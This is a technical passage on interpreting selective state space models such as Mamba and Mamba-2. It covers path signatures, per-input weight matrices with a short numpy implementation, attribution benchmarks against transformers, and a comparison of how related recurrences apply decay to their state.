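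The main tool is the signature of a path, an infinite list of integrals that describe the path's shape. The first integrals measure how far each coordinate has moved, and the next ones depend on the order of the movements. A path that goes one unit right and then one unit up has the same endpoints as a path that goes one unit up and then one unit right. But the integral of the horizontal distance covered so far, taken over the vertical movement, is 1 for the first path and 0 for the second.

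Muca Cirone and colleagues show that the state is a linear projection of such a list, built from ω and ξ. With one ω, the terms that involve only ω are the powers (ω_t − ω_s)^k/k!, and these sum to the exponential decay derived above. They also characterise what the state can approximate as the number of modes grows. Apart from a term that comes from a nonzero starting state, it is every function of the form

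```
∫ φ(ω_t − ω_s) · dξ_s
```

where φ is any continuous function. For S4 this is an ordinary convolution, since ω_t − ω_s is the lag. For Mamba, φ is a fixed kernel too, but in accumulated Δ.

This theory applies to a trained Mamba with two qualifications. Its readout is a fixed linear map, so it omits the selective C. Its most general result, that the state can capture the full signature, needs several functions ω, each with its own dense matrix. Diagonal matrices commute, so a diagonal layer has access only to the total change in each ω between s and t, not the order of the changes. This limits what the layer can compute, but it also makes its decay easy to describe.

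Stacking layers recovers the lost information. The researchers generated 100,000 random paths of 100 steps and trained models to predict an area integral for two-dimensional paths or a volume integral for three-dimensional ones. Both integrals depend on the order of the steps. A single Mamba recurrence with a linear readout did poorly, and two stacked recurrences did better. S5, whose transitions are fixed, did not learn the task with either one or two layers. The comparison model was dense, with fixed random matrices and a fitted readout. Because the tasks closely match the theory, they test whether its predictions hold in training, but not whether language models need such integrals.

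### Matrices for one input

No single kernel describes a Mamba layer for all inputs, so most work on interpreting Mamba has used the matrix W for one input at a time. Ghodsi writes any sequence layer as a sum of past inputs weighted by matrices that may depend on the whole input. In this form, fixed SSMs have static weights and Mamba has dynamic ones. His theorem on the number of attention heads needed to reproduce an SSM covers only SSMs with static weights, so the count of 256 heads for a 256-channel layer does not apply to Mamba.

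For one channel, the matrix takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np

def input_matrix(A, delta, B, C):     # shapes: (N,), (T,), (T, N), (T, N)
    tau = np.cumsum(delta)
    gap = np.tril(tau[:, None] - tau[None, :])
    decay = np.exp(gap[:, :, None] * A)
    W = np.einsum("tn,tsn,sn->ts", C, decay, delta[:, None] * B)
    return np.tril(W)
```

Multiplying the result by the recorded u should reproduce the layer's recorded output, apart from any direct term from input to output. If it does not, the most likely cause is that the layer uses a different rule to discretise B.

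Ali and colleagues derived these matrices and used them to explain predictions. A transformer layer has one attention matrix per head, but a Mamba layer has one per channel, each of which is a sum of N matrices, one per mode. A small Mamba vision model with 384 channels therefore has 128·N times as many matrices per layer as a comparable transformer with 3 heads.

Two of the paper's simplified formulas need care. The one that combines the exponentials leaves A outside the exponent, so for A = −1 and an accumulated Δ of 1 it gives −2.72 instead of the correct decay of 0.37. The other replaces softplus with ReLU, which is zero for negative arguments. This sets every Δ below 0.69 to zero, so the ten tokens with Δ = 0.1 would erase nothing. Neither problem affects the paper's experiments, which use the exact matrix.

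In plots, the matrices of a 130-million-parameter Mamba language model resembled the attention patterns of a transformer of similar size, and distant dependencies appeared in the deeper layers. In vision models, the matrices of both architectures had bands at an offset of one row of image patches, much as S4D's trained kernels peak at the pixel one row up. Patches close to the classification token had the most influence on its final vector, which determines the label. Influence that decays as Δ accumulates would produce this pattern if the average Δ varied little across the image.

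To test whether the matrices identify relevant patches, Ali and colleagues blacked out image patches in order of relevance and measured accuracy as 10% to 90% of the pixels disappeared. They did this once with the most relevant patches first and once with the least relevant first. A random order would give about the same average accuracy both times, so the gap between the two averages measures how informative the ranking is. They also compared the highlighted areas with the true outlines of the objects. The gaps below are differences between their reported averages, in percentage points:

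| Method | Gap, Mamba | Gap, transformer | Pixel accuracy, Mamba | Pixel accuracy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw matrices, averaged over layers | 16.8 | 20.1 | 67.6 | 59.7 |
| Rollout | 23.1 | 22.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Attribution with gradients | 23.0 | 32.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 |

Rollout averages a layer's matrices over its channels, adds the identity for the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. It is a path expansion for one image, without the gates. By this measure, it works about as well for Mamba as for transformers. The gradient method, designed for transformers, gains almost nothing over rollout on Mamba's gap, and Ali and colleagues say their version may need further adjustment. On film reviews, the gradient method tended to pick out fewer words in Mamba than in BERT, a transformer. In one negative review, it highlighted the rating of "1" most strongly.

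These tests show that the matrices contain useful information about relevance, but an entry W[t,s] does not in general measure the full effect of token s. Suppose the token with Δ = 2 in the earlier example has u = 0 in the channel. Its column contributes nothing to the output, so it has no relevance in a heat map. But deleting it would raise the remaining state from 0.055 to 0.41. Its effect appears only as small entries in the columns of earlier tokens, which a reader may mistake for ordinary forgetting.

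The derivative of the output includes the input's effect on the kernel, but it differs from the matrix entry. With constant Δ and B = C = u, the output at a single position is Δ·u³, so the matrix entry is Δ·u² and the derivative is 3Δ·u². Ghodsi uses the product of matrices as the effective weight for Mamba and the derivative for classical recurrent networks, so his weights for the two families are not directly comparable. As with Hyena, the matrix also depends on which signal the analyst freezes, here B or u.

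Ali and colleagues also prove that selective models, unlike S4, S5 and Hyena, mix positions with weights that depend on the input, which matches the verdicts in the table. Their proof that one Mamba channel can express everything a single transformer head can applies only to simplified models. It removes the softmax from attention and the discretisation from Mamba, then sets the state matrix to the identity. In a real Mamba layer, exp(Δ·A) approaches the identity only as Δ goes to zero, and Δ·B then also goes to zero unless B grows to compensate. To argue that a Mamba channel can do something a head cannot, they use the task of counting how many 1s in a row precede the current position. A recurrence whose decay factor equals the current input can do this because a 0 resets the count. Mamba's decay factor is never exactly zero, so its reset is only approximate.

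*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the selective layer's matrix W to the whole Mamba block. The short convolution is a fixed banded matrix. The gate multiplies each position by a number computed from the input, so it is a diagonal matrix. A SiLU has the same form because it equals its input times a sigmoid of that input. Multiplying these matrices with W gives one matrix per channel that includes every step of the block, but it still holds only for the text it was computed from.

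### Mamba-2 and other selective models

The verdicts for the earlier tools do not change for Mamba-2. According to *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), its recurrence multiplies the previous state by an input-dependent factor a[t] between 0 and 1. All entries of the state within a head therefore decay together, and the weight of input s on output t is

```
W[t,s] = (c[t]·b[s]) · a[t]·a[t−1] ··· a[s+1]
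```

where b and c are the vectors that write to the state and read from it. Mamba's list of N decay rates shrinks to one, and −ln a[t] takes the place of Δ. Equal decay rates no longer signal redundancy at all, since every mode in the head has the same one. There are also fewer matrices to inspect, because the channels in a head share one. Mamba-2 adds a normalisation step after the gate, which the extended block matrix can include as another input-dependent factor.

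Related recurrences differ mainly in how much of the decay remains fixed:

| Model | Factor applied to the state at each token | What an analyst can read from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | Constant | The decay per token, as in a gated convolution |
| Mamba | exp(Δ[t]·A), one Δ per channel | The ratios between a channel's decay rates |
| RG-LRU | exp(−c·r[t]·softplus(Λ)), with r[t] between 0 and 1 | The most that one token can erase |
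| Mamba-2 | One number between 0 and 1 per head | That all modes in a head decay together |
| Gated Linear Attention | A separate number for each state entry | No fixed ratios between entries |
| GateLoop | A separate complex number for each state entry | Neither fixed ratios nor fixed frequencies |

Muca Cirone and colleagues describe RetNet, Gated Linear Attention and GateLoop in these terms, and Sieber and colleagues give the formula for the RG-LRU. Unusually among these models, each RG-LRU channel has a fixed minimum memory in tokens. Because r[t] cannot exceed 1, a channel with a small c·softplus(Λ) cannot forget quickly, whatever the text contains. Mamba has no such minimum because Δ can grow without bound.

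Sieber and colleagues also found that an older gated recurrent network improved when they gave it Mamba's state transition, so the fixed-rate form is worth keeping for accuracy as well as readability. *Differential Mamba* (2025) notes that the per-input matrices now cover RWKV, another recurrent language model, and Griffin, which contains the RG-LRU.

In all six models, the recurrence multiplies each state entry by its own factor, so the decay between two tokens depends on the product of the factors and not on their order. A recurrence that selected among dense matrices at each token would also lose this property. The same intervening tokens in a different order could then preserve different parts of the state, and a running total would not be enough to predict which parts.
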